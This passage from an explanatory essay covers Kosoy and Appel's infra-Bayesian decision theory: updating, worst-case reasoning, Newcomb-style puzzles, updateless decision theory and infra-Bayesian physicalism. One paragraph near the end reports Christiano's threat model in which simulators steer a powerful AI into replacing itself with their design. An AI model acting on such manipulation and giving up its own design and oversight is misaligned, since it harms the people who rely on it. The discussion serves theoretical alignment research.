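where $m(f)$ is the average of $f$ weighted by $m$. The function $h$ contains the same information as the set, and Kosoy finds it the more elegant description. It is monotone, so raising the reward for some outcomes never lowers the value. It is concave, which means that a mixture of two reward functions is worth at least the average of their separate values, as with the heads and tails tickets. It also satisfies $h(0)=0$ and $h(1)=1$. Conversely, every concave and monotone function with these values and a continuity property comes from exactly one infradistribution. Mathematicians call this correspondence Legendre–Fenchel duality. An ordinary probability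 distribution is the special case in which $h$ is linear and the 15 cents in the ticket example disappear.

Suppose the agent observes an event $E$. Let $g$ be the reward it would have received outside $E$, and write $f_E g$ for the function that equals $f$ on $E$ and $g$ elsewhere. The updated value is

$$h(f \mid E, g) = \frac{h(f_E g) - h(0_E g)}{h(1_E g) - h(0_E g)}$$

The subtraction and division rescale the result so that the worst possible reward on $E$ is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In the coin example, $h(0_E g)$ is 0.25 and $h(1_E g)$ is 0.75, so saying "heads" is worth $(0.25-0.25)/0.5 = 0$ and saying "tails" is worth $(0.5-0.25)/0.5 = 0.5$. If $h$ is an ordinary expectation, the terms with $g$ cancel, leaving Bayes's rule.

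The update is dynamically consistent because neither the amount subtracted nor the denominator depends on $f$, so it ranks the agent's remaining options exactly as $h(f_E g)$ ranked them beforehand. The rule fails only if the denominator is zero, which happens when nothing on $E$ can affect the worst case. The same formula lets an agent update a prior over laws. Each law gains or loses weight according to its own denominator, which measures how much outcomes on $E$ can change the worst case under that law.

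Kosoy writes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the rule is equivalent to one that the economic theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described. They formulated theirs in terms of an ordering on functions. Kosoy and Appel expressed the rule with concave functionals and convex sets, and applied it to agents that learn over many steps.

To update consistently, an infra-Bayesian agent cannot keep its beliefs separate from its goals. A Bayesian agent can update without reference to its goals, but $g$ depends on the agent's reward function and on how it would have acted in other situations. Demski and Garrabrant had noted that an agent that gives up Bayes's rule tends to come into conflict with its later selves. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by carrying forward everything its earlier self cared about. This also settles some puzzles about agents that other agents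 predict. Kosoy has since doubted that the update rule is essential to the programme, and she thinks good learning algorithms matter more in practice.

### Whether the worst case is too gloomy

An agent that knows little may be unable to rule out disaster whatever it does, so a rule that considers only the worst case might leave it with nothing worth doing. The prior over laws removes part of this problem. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 95 percent to a law that describes an ordinary slot machine, and 5 percent to a law that allows anything at all, including a meteor strike. Under the second law every policy has a worst-case value of zero. If two levers guarantee 0.7 and 0.4 under the first law, their overall values are 0.665 and 0.38, so the ranking stays the same. Hypotheses under which the agent can't improve the worst case don't affect its choice. If the agent instead had full Knightian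 uncertainty about the meteor within a single law, it would plan only for the meteor. The theory's results therefore depend heavily on which uncertainties are given probabilities and which are left open.

Kosoy defends assuming the worst case because it produces guarantees. If the class of laws is learnable, a patient agent earns at least as much as any true law guarantees. An agent that assumes the best case has no such guarantee, because the best case may not happen. An older rule, minimax regret, picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Kosoy also finds this rule tempting, but points out that it reduces to the maximin rule if hypotheses may depend on the agent's reward function.

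She also argues that the framework is broader than it seems. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she shows how to turn each environment in an ordinary class into an imprecise law, so that learning these laws amounts to agnostic learning of the original class. She adds that the whole theory can still be written as expected-utility maximisation in a zero-sum game against Murphy.

Kosoy describes the theory as a synthesis of Bayesian and frequentist ideas. Frequentists define probability as the limit of a frequency, which is undefined if the frequency never settles. In Gelb's sequence of one head, two tails, four heads and so on, the share of heads swings forever between about one third and two thirds. Kosoy suggests replacing the missing limit with the convex hull of all the limit points, which here is the interval from one third to two thirds. The theory also offers guarantees for each law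 separately, as frequentists want. It keeps priors and updating from Bayesianism, which let it define the best policy even for an unlearnable class of hypotheses. Unlike regret, this best policy doesn't depend on how the designer divides a prior into hypotheses.

A regret guarantee means little if the benchmark is low. The agent in the betting game has zero infra-Bayesian regret even though it earns one dollar every two tosses on a sequence where a perfect predictor would earn twice as much. Adding sharper laws to the class raises the benchmark. Under one such law, every toss is the opposite of the one before it, which guarantees $T-1$ dollars because only the first toss is open. An agent can abstain on the first toss and then bet on a change every time. If an odd toss ever breaks the pattern, it abstains on odd tosses from then on. This agent has no regret under the sharper law and at most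 one dollar of regret under the weaker one. Both laws are true of the alternating coin, so the agent has to meet the benchmark set by the strongest true law in the class.

One reader imagined a sequence in which the even bits are fair and another agent chooses the odd ones, probably with some preference for 1. A cautious person might place a small bet on 1, but an agent whose law leaves the odd bits entirely open never would. Here too, a law with a narrower credal set would let the agent bet. If the odd bits are 1 with a probability of at least 0.6, a one-dollar bet at even odds has an expected profit of at least 20 cents. But someone has to include such a law in the hypothesis class.

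Another reader questioned the pessimism itself. Pessimism about whatever the agent has not modelled is reasonable for a human body or a city, because most random changes make them worse. But in a minefield left over from a war, a random explosion clears a mine and makes things better, while an agent whose laws leave the effect of the explosion open will assume it makes things worse. This is a fair objection to worst-case reasoning as a general guide to risk, but it doesn't affect the guarantee, which requires only that some law in the class be true.

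### The hot stove

Kosoy's theory was supposed to capture how a person learns that a hot stove burns and stops touching it, without a theory of the rest of the universe. Matolcsi doubts that it does. Suppose an agent has learned that the stove always burns its hand, but knows no laws about anything else. It expects everything else to go as badly as possible. Then the rain stops, and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. It has now done better than the worst case, so it could burn its hand and still meet its low-regret guarantee, which no longer gives it a reason to avoid the stove.

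Kosoy reduced the problem to a small example. Each day is good or bad, and a bad day adds a loss of 1. The agent can also do something useless that adds a loss of 0.1, such as touching the stove. Its hypothesis doesn't constrain which days are good. If it never touches the stove, its worst case is a loss of 1 a day. Touching the stove only after a good day has the same worst case, because Murphy does the most damage by making every day bad, so both policies are optimal. But if every day is in fact good, an agent following the second policy touches the stove every day after the first, for no benefit.

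A law about the rest of the world would help, for instance that everything unrelated to the stove causes the agent an average loss of at most a certain amount. Matolcsi asks over what period the average should run. If the law requires some good events in every stretch of a fixed length, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will break it. A law about the agent's whole lifetime cannot be learned. His example is a stove that burns the agent for half its life and then turns things into gold, which the agent could test only by spending half its life touching stoves.

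Kosoy first replied that the agent touches the stove because it is exploring, and that scientists who played with chemicals may have looked equally foolish to their neighbours. Matolcsi objected that his agent had already felt the stove burn many times, and that the weather should not undo what it had learned. Kosoy accepted that a regret bound does not rule out the behaviour, but she expected natural algorithms to avoid it, since they try an action only when some plausible hypothesis recommends it.

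She then looked for a stricter requirement, and first proposed that an agent should converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise enters its hypothesis. With noise, some days are good whatever Murphy does, so useless burns make the agent worse off and the second policy is no longer optimal. She soon withdrew the proposal in this form, because two laws can be true at once, one stricter than the other, and there may be no single policy that is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never rule out that doing so helps in some way. Only an agent with a perfect model could rule this out, and such an agent would never do better than it expected.

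### Suffering that makes no difference

Matolcsi's most serious objection concerns what he and Kosoy call the monotonicity principle, under which an agent acts as if no event had negative value. This is much stronger than monotonicity in the mathematics, which means only that better outcomes never have lower values. The principle first appeared in infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later extension of the theory to agents without a privileged viewpoint, but Matolcsi argues that it follows from infra-Bayesianism itself, given some reasonable assumptions.

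His main assumption is that if torturing a person is bad, torturing a thousand exact copies in exactly the same way is less than a thousand times as bad. Many people find this plausible for computer simulations, since running the same program on a second machine seems to add little, and Kosoy shares the view. Suppose someone offers an agent a deal in which it creates a person and tortures him for a hundred years, and in return a child gets an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about every part of the universe it has not observed, so it assumes that enormous numbers of identical tortures are already happening there. If badness grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, adding one more torture to $10^{30}$ makes almost no difference. The ice cream is good, so in the worst case no copies of it exist elsewhere and this one counts in full, which leads the agent to accept the deal.

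Kosoy agrees that the principle is a serious problem, though she has sometimes considered accepting it, because an agent that creates suffering gives up the chance to create happiness instead, and so might create little suffering in practice. Matolcsi strongly rejects this reasoning. Kosoy answers his wider claim by arguing that the principle follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism assumes this because it gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties. She conjectures that these properties are important for learning, but does not know whether they are necessary. She adds that she is not proposing to build a powerful autonomous AI on the first set of philosophical assumptions that occurred to her.

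The rule for mixing laws supports her reply. Suppose the torture is 100 times as bad as the ice cream is good. Under a law that allows unlimited hidden copies, the deal is worth about +1. Under a law that rules them out, it is worth −99. If the agent gives the second law a weight of only 2 percent, the deal is worth

$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-99) = -1$$

and the agent refuses. Matolcsi's conclusion therefore requires that practically all the agent's laws leave room for the hidden copies. The weight on the second law has to come from the prior, however, because no observation can show what happens in places that the agent never observes.

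## Predictors and counterfactuals: the decision puzzles recast

Kosoy's boldest claim for infra-Bayesianism is that it solves most of the decision puzzles that MIRI had collected. The usual recipe for a decision is

$$\arg\max_{a} f(a)$$

where $f$ gives the value of the outcome of each action $a$. Alexei, the video-game player, always has such a function. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent does not, and three well-known puzzles show different reasons why.

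### Three ways to lose the function

In the five-and-ten problem, the universe is a program that takes no input and runs the agent's program. The agent's program returns only one answer, so the universe has only one outcome. To compare the two bills, the agent must reason about something logically impossible, which makes the spurious proof possible. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this rules out most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning. They add that an agent that wrongly thinks an action is bad doesn't take it, and so may never get the feedback that would correct the error.

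In Newcomb's problem, the predictor Omega puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. There are two ways to define the payoff as a function of the player's choice. If the closed box's contents stay fixed, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If the contents vary with the choice, taking only the closed box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, so it holds the contents fixed and recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the contents and recommends taking only the closed box.

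Counterfactual mugging involves a situation that never arises. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the player for $100. On tails, it pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid on heads. A player who sees heads can gain nothing by paying, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth

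$$0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. What the player receives on tails depends on what they would have done on heads, so no function of the action they actually take can describe it.

Evidential decision theory gets Newcomb's problem right but fails elsewhere. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of XOR blackmail. A house has a 1 percent chance of having termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether it has them, and can predict the owner, sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not. The letter states this condition. An evidential decision theorist who receives it pays, because paying is then evidence that there are no termites. But owners who pay get the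 letter whenever there are no termites, and lose $10,990 on average, while owners who refuse lose $10,000. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, but it gets Newcomb's problem wrong, so neither theory is right in every case.

### Murphy makes the prediction

An ordinary hypothesis in reinforcement learning describes how the environment responds to what the agent has done so far, so it cannot express the claim that Omega knows what the agent will do. *Belief functions and decision theory*, a 2020 instalment of Appel and Kosoy's series, gets around this by using a separate copy of the environment for each policy that Omega might predict. The law leaves open which copy is real, so Murphy chooses the prediction. If the agent acts against the prediction, it goes to a state of infinite reward called Nirvana.

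The table gives the player's winnings in Newcomb's problem for each choice and each prediction.

| Player takes | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closed box only | 1,000,000 | ∞ | 1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | ∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Murphy wants to keep the player's winnings low, so he avoids mismatches by predicting correctly. The player then compares a guarantee of $1,000,000 with one of $1,000, and takes only the closed box. This result depends on the rule about mismatches. With ordinary payoffs, taking only the closed box could leave the player with nothing, while taking both would guarantee at least $1,000, so the maximin rule would recommend both.

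On AXRP, Kosoy defended the rule by pointing out that it agrees with everything the agent will see. Omega predicts well, so the agent never sees a false prediction and never finds out that Nirvana does not exist. The agent also does not waste effort looking for Nirvana. The theory requires that Murphy can always keep the agent out of Nirvana, whatever the agent's policy.

Infinite reward still looks like a trick, as the AXRP interviewer remarked. Kosoy and Appel later expressed the same idea more naturally by treating a mismatch as a contradiction, so the credal set that describes what happens next is empty. The theory takes the minimum over this set, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite, so the infinite reward follows from the definition.

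*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* develops a milder version that uses contributions. A contribution assigns each outcome $x$ a number $\theta(x)$ between 0 and 1, like a probability distribution, except that the total may fall short of 1:

$$\sum_{x} \theta(x) \le 1$$

The missing amount is the probability of a contradiction. The theory assigns each outcome a loss between 0 and 1, and Murphy tries to make the loss large. The missing amount adds no loss, so a contradiction is as good for the agent as the best possible outcome.

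This is enough for counterfactual mugging, though only just. Suppose the player's policy is to pay. If Murphy predicts this, the policy is worth $4,950. If he predicts a refusal, there is a half chance of a contradiction, which counts as $10,000, and a half chance of getting nothing, so the policy is worth $5,000. Murphy therefore predicts correctly, since that makes the policy worth $50 less. If the player's policy is to refuse, Murphy predicts that too and the policy is worth nothing, so the player pays. By the same method, the player refuses the blackmailer. *Belief functions and decision theory* warns that a finite bonus for mismatches, unlike an infinite one, cannot always deter Murphy from predicting falsely. It works only if the agent has a reasonable chance of exposing a false prediction, and can do so soon enough.

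### The full box that the player never sees

The method fails when the agent has no way to test the prediction. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and Omega puts the million in its box only if it predicts that the player would take that box alone on seeing it full. A player who would do so gets the million and leaves the $1,000 in the other box, while a player who would take both finds Omega's box empty and gets only the $1,000.

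An agent could plan to take only the million-dollar box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. If Murphy predicts this, the agent gets $1,000,000. But Murphy can instead predict that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the full one. Omega then leaves that box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000. The agent never sees a full box, so nothing contradicts the false prediction. The plan therefore guarantees only $1,000, the same as always taking both boxes. The agent has no reason to prefer it, even though it would in fact earn $1,000,000.

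A small change in Omega's rule removes the problem. Suppose Omega leaves the box empty only if it predicts that the player would take both boxes on seeing it empty. If Murphy makes this prediction falsely, the player ends up in the situation it describes and takes only the empty box, which contradicts the prediction. To avoid this, Murphy has to fill the box, and the player can then take both and leave with $1,001,000.

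Kosoy and Appel call the condition that separates these cases pseudocausality. Let $\nu^{\pi}$ be the distribution of histories when the agent follows policy $\pi$ in problem $\nu$, and let $C_{\pi^*}$ be the set of histories in which every action is one that $\pi^*$ would have taken. The problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\operatorname{supp}(\nu^{\pi}) \subseteq C_{\pi^*} \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \text{ is optimal}$$

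where $\operatorname{supp}$ means the set of histories with positive probability. In other words, if a policy never visibly departs from the best one, it must be just as good. The transparent problem breaks this rule. A player who always takes both boxes only ever sees an empty box and takes $1,000, which is how the best policy would act on seeing an empty box. The two differ only over a full box, which this player never sees. The original Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging are all pseudocausal. For such problems, a theorem shows that the best loss the agent can guarantee converges to the true optimum in the long run.

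A little noise makes the transparent problem pseudocausal. Suppose Omega sometimes errs, and fills the box 1 percent of the time even for a player who would take both. Now a false prediction about a player who would take only the full box has a 1 percent chance of leading that player to a full box and a contradiction. With infinite reward for mismatches, any such chance is enough to deter Murphy, so the player's guarantee rises to $1,000,000. A player who always takes both can count on only

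$$0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

dollars. With the milder rule, the two players' guarantees are still equal in a single round, because a contradiction is worth only $1,001,000. But a contradiction in any round removes the whole history from Murphy's calculation. If he made the false prediction in 700 rounds running, less than 0.1 percent of the probability would remain. In the long run he does better to predict correctly, and the agent learns to take only the full box.

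If Omega makes no mistakes, the agent can supply the noise by occasionally doing the opposite of what it intends. Omega then has to predict the intention, and it fills the box according to the action the agent actually takes. Kosoy noted on AXRP that learning algorithms often need random exploration anyway, but she called the solution "a little hacky" and saw no deep philosophical justification for it. She and Appel devised another version in which branches that never happen have infinitesimal probabilities, but this makes the mathematics much more complicated.

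The theory also limits how far ahead Omega can look. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, Omega may make it a condition of filling the box that it predicts the player will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds. It may not require the player to take one box forever, because a change of policy in the remote future would then have a large effect today. The proof in *Belief functions and decision theory* that a best policy exists depends on this restriction.

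Kosoy suggests that pseudocausality might be a condition of fairness. Every decision theory needs one, since Omega could always punish agents who follow that theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed that a problem is fair if the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it reaches its decision. Kosoy's condition is stricter, because it forbids the environment from punishing an agent for what it would do in a situation of probability zero. She was unsure whether this was good enough. The transparent problem gives strong reason for doubt, because it doesn't single out any kind of agent and the better policy is easy to see. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* concedes that functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, gives the best answer in all the paper's examples, and describes the infra-Bayesian approach as an approximation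 to it. The advantage it claims for the infra-Bayesian theory is that a learning agent can run it as code.

### Whether the puzzles have been solved or replaced

Kosoy considers a puzzle solved if an agent can build a model of it that leads to the right action. She starts from repeated play, whereas decision theorists usually start from a causal diagram. The guarantees in Newcomb's problem are the same for a single round, but the agent needs repeated rounds to learn that it is playing against Omega. If its prior includes the law with Omega and it achieves low regret for that law, it must end up taking one box, because taking both would leave it $999,000 short of its benchmark in every round.

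A sceptic could object that the designer puts the answer in by hand, because writing a law in which false predictions lead to Nirvana means deciding in advance to ignore them. In Newcomb's problem, the resulting agent behaves like an evidential decision theorist who is certain that Omega never errs. Counterfactual mugging weakens this objection, because there the evidential decision theorist refuses and the infra-Bayesian agent pays. The designer also doesn't have to know the right action in advance, since the same method finds it for every pseudocausal problem. The objection still has force when the agent meets a problem only once, because a single round gives it little chance to learn which law is true, and its choice then depends on how much weight the designer gave to the law with Omega.

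The recipe also involves a choice about how to treat impossible actions, which matters in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose there is one copy of the universe for each bill that the agent's program might take. The infra-Bayesian version counts an impossible combination of action and copy as infinitely good, so Murphy never uses it, and it can never be a reason to avoid an action. If the agent takes the 10, it gets 10 in the matching copy and reaches a contradiction in the other, so its worst case is 10. Taking the 5 has a worst case of 5. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, by contrast, the impossibility of taking the 10 allows the spurious proof that it is worthless.

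A designer can use this to build an agent that takes the 10. But this does not explain how an agent that can prove what it will do should make sense of doing something else, the question that puzzled Demski and Garrabrant. The infra-Bayesian agent never faces that question, because it compares policies under laws that leave its own behaviour open and learns from experience which laws are true. Whether this solves the puzzle depends on whether real agents ever need to be able to prove what they will do, as an agent that meant to rewrite its own program might.

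### Paying forever for one toss of a coin

Counterfactual mugging also suggests that an agent that always honours its earlier plans, as updateless decision theory recommends, may be unable to learn. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski (2024) imagined that Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, explaining that it is still using the original toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 a week to a player who would have kept paying in this situation. Under the prior, the weekly bargain is as good as the single one, so the updateless agent pays forever. By the hundredth week it has lost $10,000 because of what it would have gained had the coin landed the other way. Demski expected readers to feel even more uneasy if Omega used a binary digit of $\pi$ instead of a coin.

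His stronger argument is about the prior. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what world it lives in, but a broad prior contains strange possibilities, such as a Lizard World whose inhabitants reward anyone who would refuse Omega on Earth. Suppose the agent gives Earth and Lizard World equal probability, and the lizards' reward is $6,000. Refusing is then worth $3,000 under the prior, and paying only half of $4,950, or $2,475. The agent can see that it is on Earth, but it still refuses because of the reward it would have received in Lizard World. Demski therefore considers the idea that updateless decision theory solves counterfactual mugging somewhat imaginary, because it assumes that the agent's prior contains nothing of this kind.

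Demski considers a compromise that he calls Eventual Learning. Let $P_n$ be the agent's prior after it has updated on its first $n$ observations. At time $t$ the agent makes updateless decisions with the prior $P_{f(t)}$, where $f(t)$ grows without limit but may lag far behind $t$. With $f(t)=\sqrt{t}$, an agent at step 10,000 would use what it had learned by step 100. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, this agent keeps paying, because it has not yet updated on the latest toss. If Omega keeps using the same old toss, the agent eventually updates on the result and stops paying. Demski does not insist that every rational agent behave this way. His main point is that updateless decision theory can prevent learning, even though anyone who applies it to a puzzle assumes that the agent has already learned what the puzzle is.

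*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers the objection that an agent that updates will break its earlier plans, and so has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't update. Demski replies that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged, and that one with a broad prior would probably modify itself out of ignorance. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) later sketched results in *Understanding Trust* on when several versions of updateless decision theory do preserve themselves.

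Readers of the post disagreed about how much of the problem is specific to updateless agents. One pointed out that an ordinary Bayesian might avoid apples all its life because its prior includes a god who rewards this after death. Demski accepted the point but thought updateless agents were worse off because they must also worry about the lizards. Another reader argued that no general solution exists, because an agent that updates on a fact gives up the benefit of not having updated on it. Demski answered that an agent facing the same offer many times could accept it only some of the time.

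In a December 2025 discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Kosoy agreed that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn. She compared this conflict to the problem of traps. An agent can be careful about irreversible mistakes only by relying on its prior, and this keeps it from discovering some opportunities. She proposes that an agent should be updateless about physical uncertainty but learn about logical uncertainty. She expects that a regret condition from her later theory, formal computational realism, captures this distinction and implies something like Eventual Learning, but she has not yet proved it.

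Taken literally, Kosoy's rule means that the agent pays every week if Omega used a real coin, but eventually stops if Omega used a digit of $\pi$. One reader of Demski's post had a similar intuition, and would pay every time for the coin but never for the digit. Eventual Learning treats the two cases alike, because the agent eventually updates on everything it has seen.

The mathematics of laws shows why a learning agent has to draw such a line somewhere. If a single law contains the fair coin, Omega asks for the money half the time, which tests its prediction, so the agent pays. Now suppose each result of the toss has its own law, with a prior weight of one half. Under the tails law, Omega never asks, so Murphy can falsely predict a refusal without risking a contradiction, and the agent gets nothing whatever its policy. Under the heads law, paying loses $100 a week. The agent therefore refuses.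 Dividing the coin between two laws makes Omega's reward depend on a situation of probability zero, which is also the defect in the transparent Newcomb's problem. Kosoy's rule keeps physical chance inside a single law and treats logical facts as something to learn.

### The verdicts

Demski and Kosoy now agree on more than their starting points would suggest, since neither thinks an agent should stick to its prior about everything. They still differ on several of the puzzles.

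| Problem | Demski and Garrabrant | Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten | Open, because no theory explains how an agent that knows its own program can weigh an action it will not take | On her approach, the agent learns what each bill is worth and needs no proofs about its own program |
| Newcomb's problem | Open as a question about copies and predictors, though Demski largely accepts that repeated play can solve it | Solved, if the agent's prior includes the law with Omega |
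| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Updateless decision theory gives the right answer, if the agent's prior is right | Solved if there is some noise. With a perfect predictor the basic theory fails, and the problem may be unfair |
| Counterfactual mugging with a coin | The agent should pay, but Demski doubts that it should go on paying forever for the same toss | Solved, and the agent should pay |
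| Counterfactual mugging with a digit of $\pi$ | Open, because nobody knows how to combine updateless decisions with uncertainty about logic | The agent should learn the digit, though the proof that her regret condition ensures this is future work |

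## Infra-Bayesian physicalism from 2021: removing the agent's privileged viewpoint

The infra-Bayesian agent of 2020 can leave most of its world undescribed, but it is still dualistic, since its laws and rewards concern only its own actions and observations. Kosoy and Appel tried to remove this dualism in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), which they presented as a theory of naturalized induction. Naturalized induction, one of the problems Demski and Garrabrant list, is the problem of how an agent can learn a model of a world that includes itself.

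### A towel over the camera

Kosoy and Appel wanted to correct a fault that Kosoy calls Cartesian privilege. Scientists call a theory simple if it has short equations for the basic things it describes, such as particles or fields. AIXI's prior instead favours a hypothesis if a short program can turn the agent's actions into its percepts. Such a program needs both the laws of physics and bridge rules, which locate the agent in the universe and translate the physical state there into, for example, the pixels of its camera. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take more bits to write down than the laws do.

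The extra length might not matter much for prediction, since a universal predictor can learn a thousand-bit hypothesis with about a thousand bits of loss. An agent that acts can lose far more, because in a password game each extra bit doubles the time needed. Bridge rules also distort the comparison between hypotheses. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that physics works as usual until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature doubles. Stated in terms of pixels, this is barely longer than ordinary physics. If the extra clause takes 20 bits, the hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. Experience can't change that ratio before the first blackout, because until then both hypotheses make the same predictions.

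Written in terms of particles, the clause would have to single out one camera from all the matter in the universe. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this would take about as many bits as the agent's source code. If that code were 10,000 bits long, the hypothesis would start with a relative weight of $2^{-10{,}000}$, and the agent could ignore it.

A dualistic agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it gives a theory such as evolution no credit for explaining how the agent came to be. In a second AXRP interview, Daniel Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy described a stranger problem that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out. Intelligent beings in a simpler universe might simulate everything a powerful AI in our world observes, and write the results into something easy to locate, such as the spins of a few electrons. The hypothesis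 that the AI lives in their simulation would then need only short bridge rules. If this made the hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the true one, the AI would consider it $2^{100}$ times likelier. The simulators could then make the AI expect a disaster unless it replaced itself with a design of theirs. By the time the prediction failed, the AI would already have made the change.

### Caring about what nobody observes

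AIXI's goals have the same limitation as its hypotheses, because its reward is part of its percepts. The problem that Kosoy calls value ontology is what a goal refers to when the agent cares about something it never observes. The obvious workaround is to translate such goals into observations. Let $U(\omega)$ be the value of a state of the world $\omega$. A prior over worlds and observations gives each sequence of observations $o$ the value

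$$\tilde U(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(\omega) \mid o\,\big]$$

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that this is not good enough. Efficient learning requires assumptions about the goal, such as that it has a simple structure. These assumptions may be natural for $U$ but hard to justify for $\tilde U$. Different agents also have different observations, so their translated goals have no common domain, and we cannot say what it means for two agents to want the same thing.

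The remaining reason is that regret bounds are supposed to hold in each possible world separately. The translation averages over worlds, so a bound for $\tilde U$ may imply little about $U$. Suppose a charity can send mosquito nets or fund a clinic, and it sees only receipts. The nets prevent ten cases of malaria if they arrive and none if thieves sell them. If these two worlds are equally likely, the receipt for the nets has a value of 5 in both. The clinic prevents four cases in either world, so the charity sends nets and has no regret measured by receipts. In the world with thieves, it has prevented no cases when it could have prevented four. No learner could do better, because the receipts are identical, but a theory of observed rewards cannot represent the loss.

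### Testing whether a world runs a program

Kosoy and Appel's construction begins with two sets, $\Phi$ and $\Gamma$. $\Phi$ contains the possible states or histories of the physical universe. It can differ between hypotheses, so one can describe the world in atoms and another in tables and chairs. $\Gamma$ is the same for every hypothesis. Each member of $\Gamma$, which Kosoy and Appel call a computational universe, assigns an output to every program on a long list. With three programs that each output 0 or 1, $\Gamma$ has eight members. Only one of them is correct, but an agent with limited computing time doesn't know which.

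A physicalist hypothesis $\Theta$ is a joint belief about both sets, represented by a convex set of contributions (distributions with totals of at most 1, as in the treatment of predictors) over pairs $(\gamma,\phi)$. The hypothesis can link the two parts of a pair, for example by requiring that when someone runs a program on a computer, the number on the screen matches the program's output, whatever that output is.

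This link provides a test for which programs a world runs. If a world runs a program, a different output would make some physical difference. Take a program that outputs 0 or 1, and suppose the hypothesis leaves the output open. Let $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ be the distributions of physical states in the two cases. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability the hypothesis allows for the program not running is

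$$1 - d(\phi_0,\phi_1), \qquad d(\phi_0,\phi_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x\in\Phi}\big|\phi_0(x)-\phi_1(x)\big|$$

The distance $d$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no state in common.

For example, suppose an agent's program receives the colour of a room as input and decides which arm to raise. The table shows the results of the test for this program with the input "red" in three small worlds.

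| World | State if the program's output is "left" | State if it is "right" | Distance | Does the world run the program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rock and nothing else | Rock | Rock | 0 | Nothing shows that it does |
| A robot with this program in a red room | Left arm up | Right arm up | 1 | Yes |
| The same robot, but 40 percent of the time its battery is flat and its left arm sticks up | Left arm up | Right arm up 60 percent of the time, otherwise left | 0.6 | Yes, with a probability of at least 0.6 |

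An agent can obtain its own source code as a quine does. Instead of using bridge rules, it can then check, for each hypothesis, on which inputs the world runs this code. The robot's world runs it on "red", so under that hypothesis the agent expects to see a red room. It doesn't expect a green room, because the code's output for "green" makes no difference in that world.

The test for whether a program is running depends on imprecise beliefs. Kosoy explained in the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that with ordinary probability distributions, more or less every program would count as running. An agent can ask what a program's output changes only if it leaves that output open.

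With many programs, the physical state may reveal only some facts about their outputs. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach to each pair $(\gamma,\phi)$ a set $\alpha$ of computational universes that the physical state does not tell apart. If the only computation in the world is a calculator showing that 7 × 9 is 63, $\alpha$ contains every computational universe with that answer, whatever the other programs output. The bridge transform $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ turns a hypothesis into a belief about triples $(\gamma,\alpha,\phi)$. A contribution $\theta$ belongs to it if $\gamma$ always lies in $\alpha$ and if, for every function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$,

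$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi\,(s\times \mathrm{id})_*\,\theta \;\in\; \Theta$$

Here $s$ changes the programs' outputs, $\chi$ discards the cases in which the new outputs fall outside $\alpha$, and $\mathrm{pr}$ drops $\alpha$. The original hypothesis must allow whatever remains. In the second world of the table, "left arm up" cannot occur with a set $\alpha$ that contains both outputs, because changing the output to "right" would pair "right" with a raised left arm, which the hypothesis excludes.

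### Goals and choices

The agent's loss is a function of $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, so it depends on which programs the world runs and what they output. A selfish agent's goal concerns its own program, for example that the world runs it with the observation of a warm bath. An agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics that defines "diamond", and it wants the world to run computations that simulate such physics with many diamonds. All agents' goals thus have the same domain, and they remain defined when the agent's physics changes because they never referred to $\Phi$.

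This means a thing and a perfect simulation of it have the same value. Filan asked about a quantum world that simulates classical physics and a classical world that simulates quantum physics, and Kosoy agreed that a physicalist agent cannot prefer one to the other. She finds this liberating in one respect, because the agent doesn't have to worry about whether its own world is a simulation.

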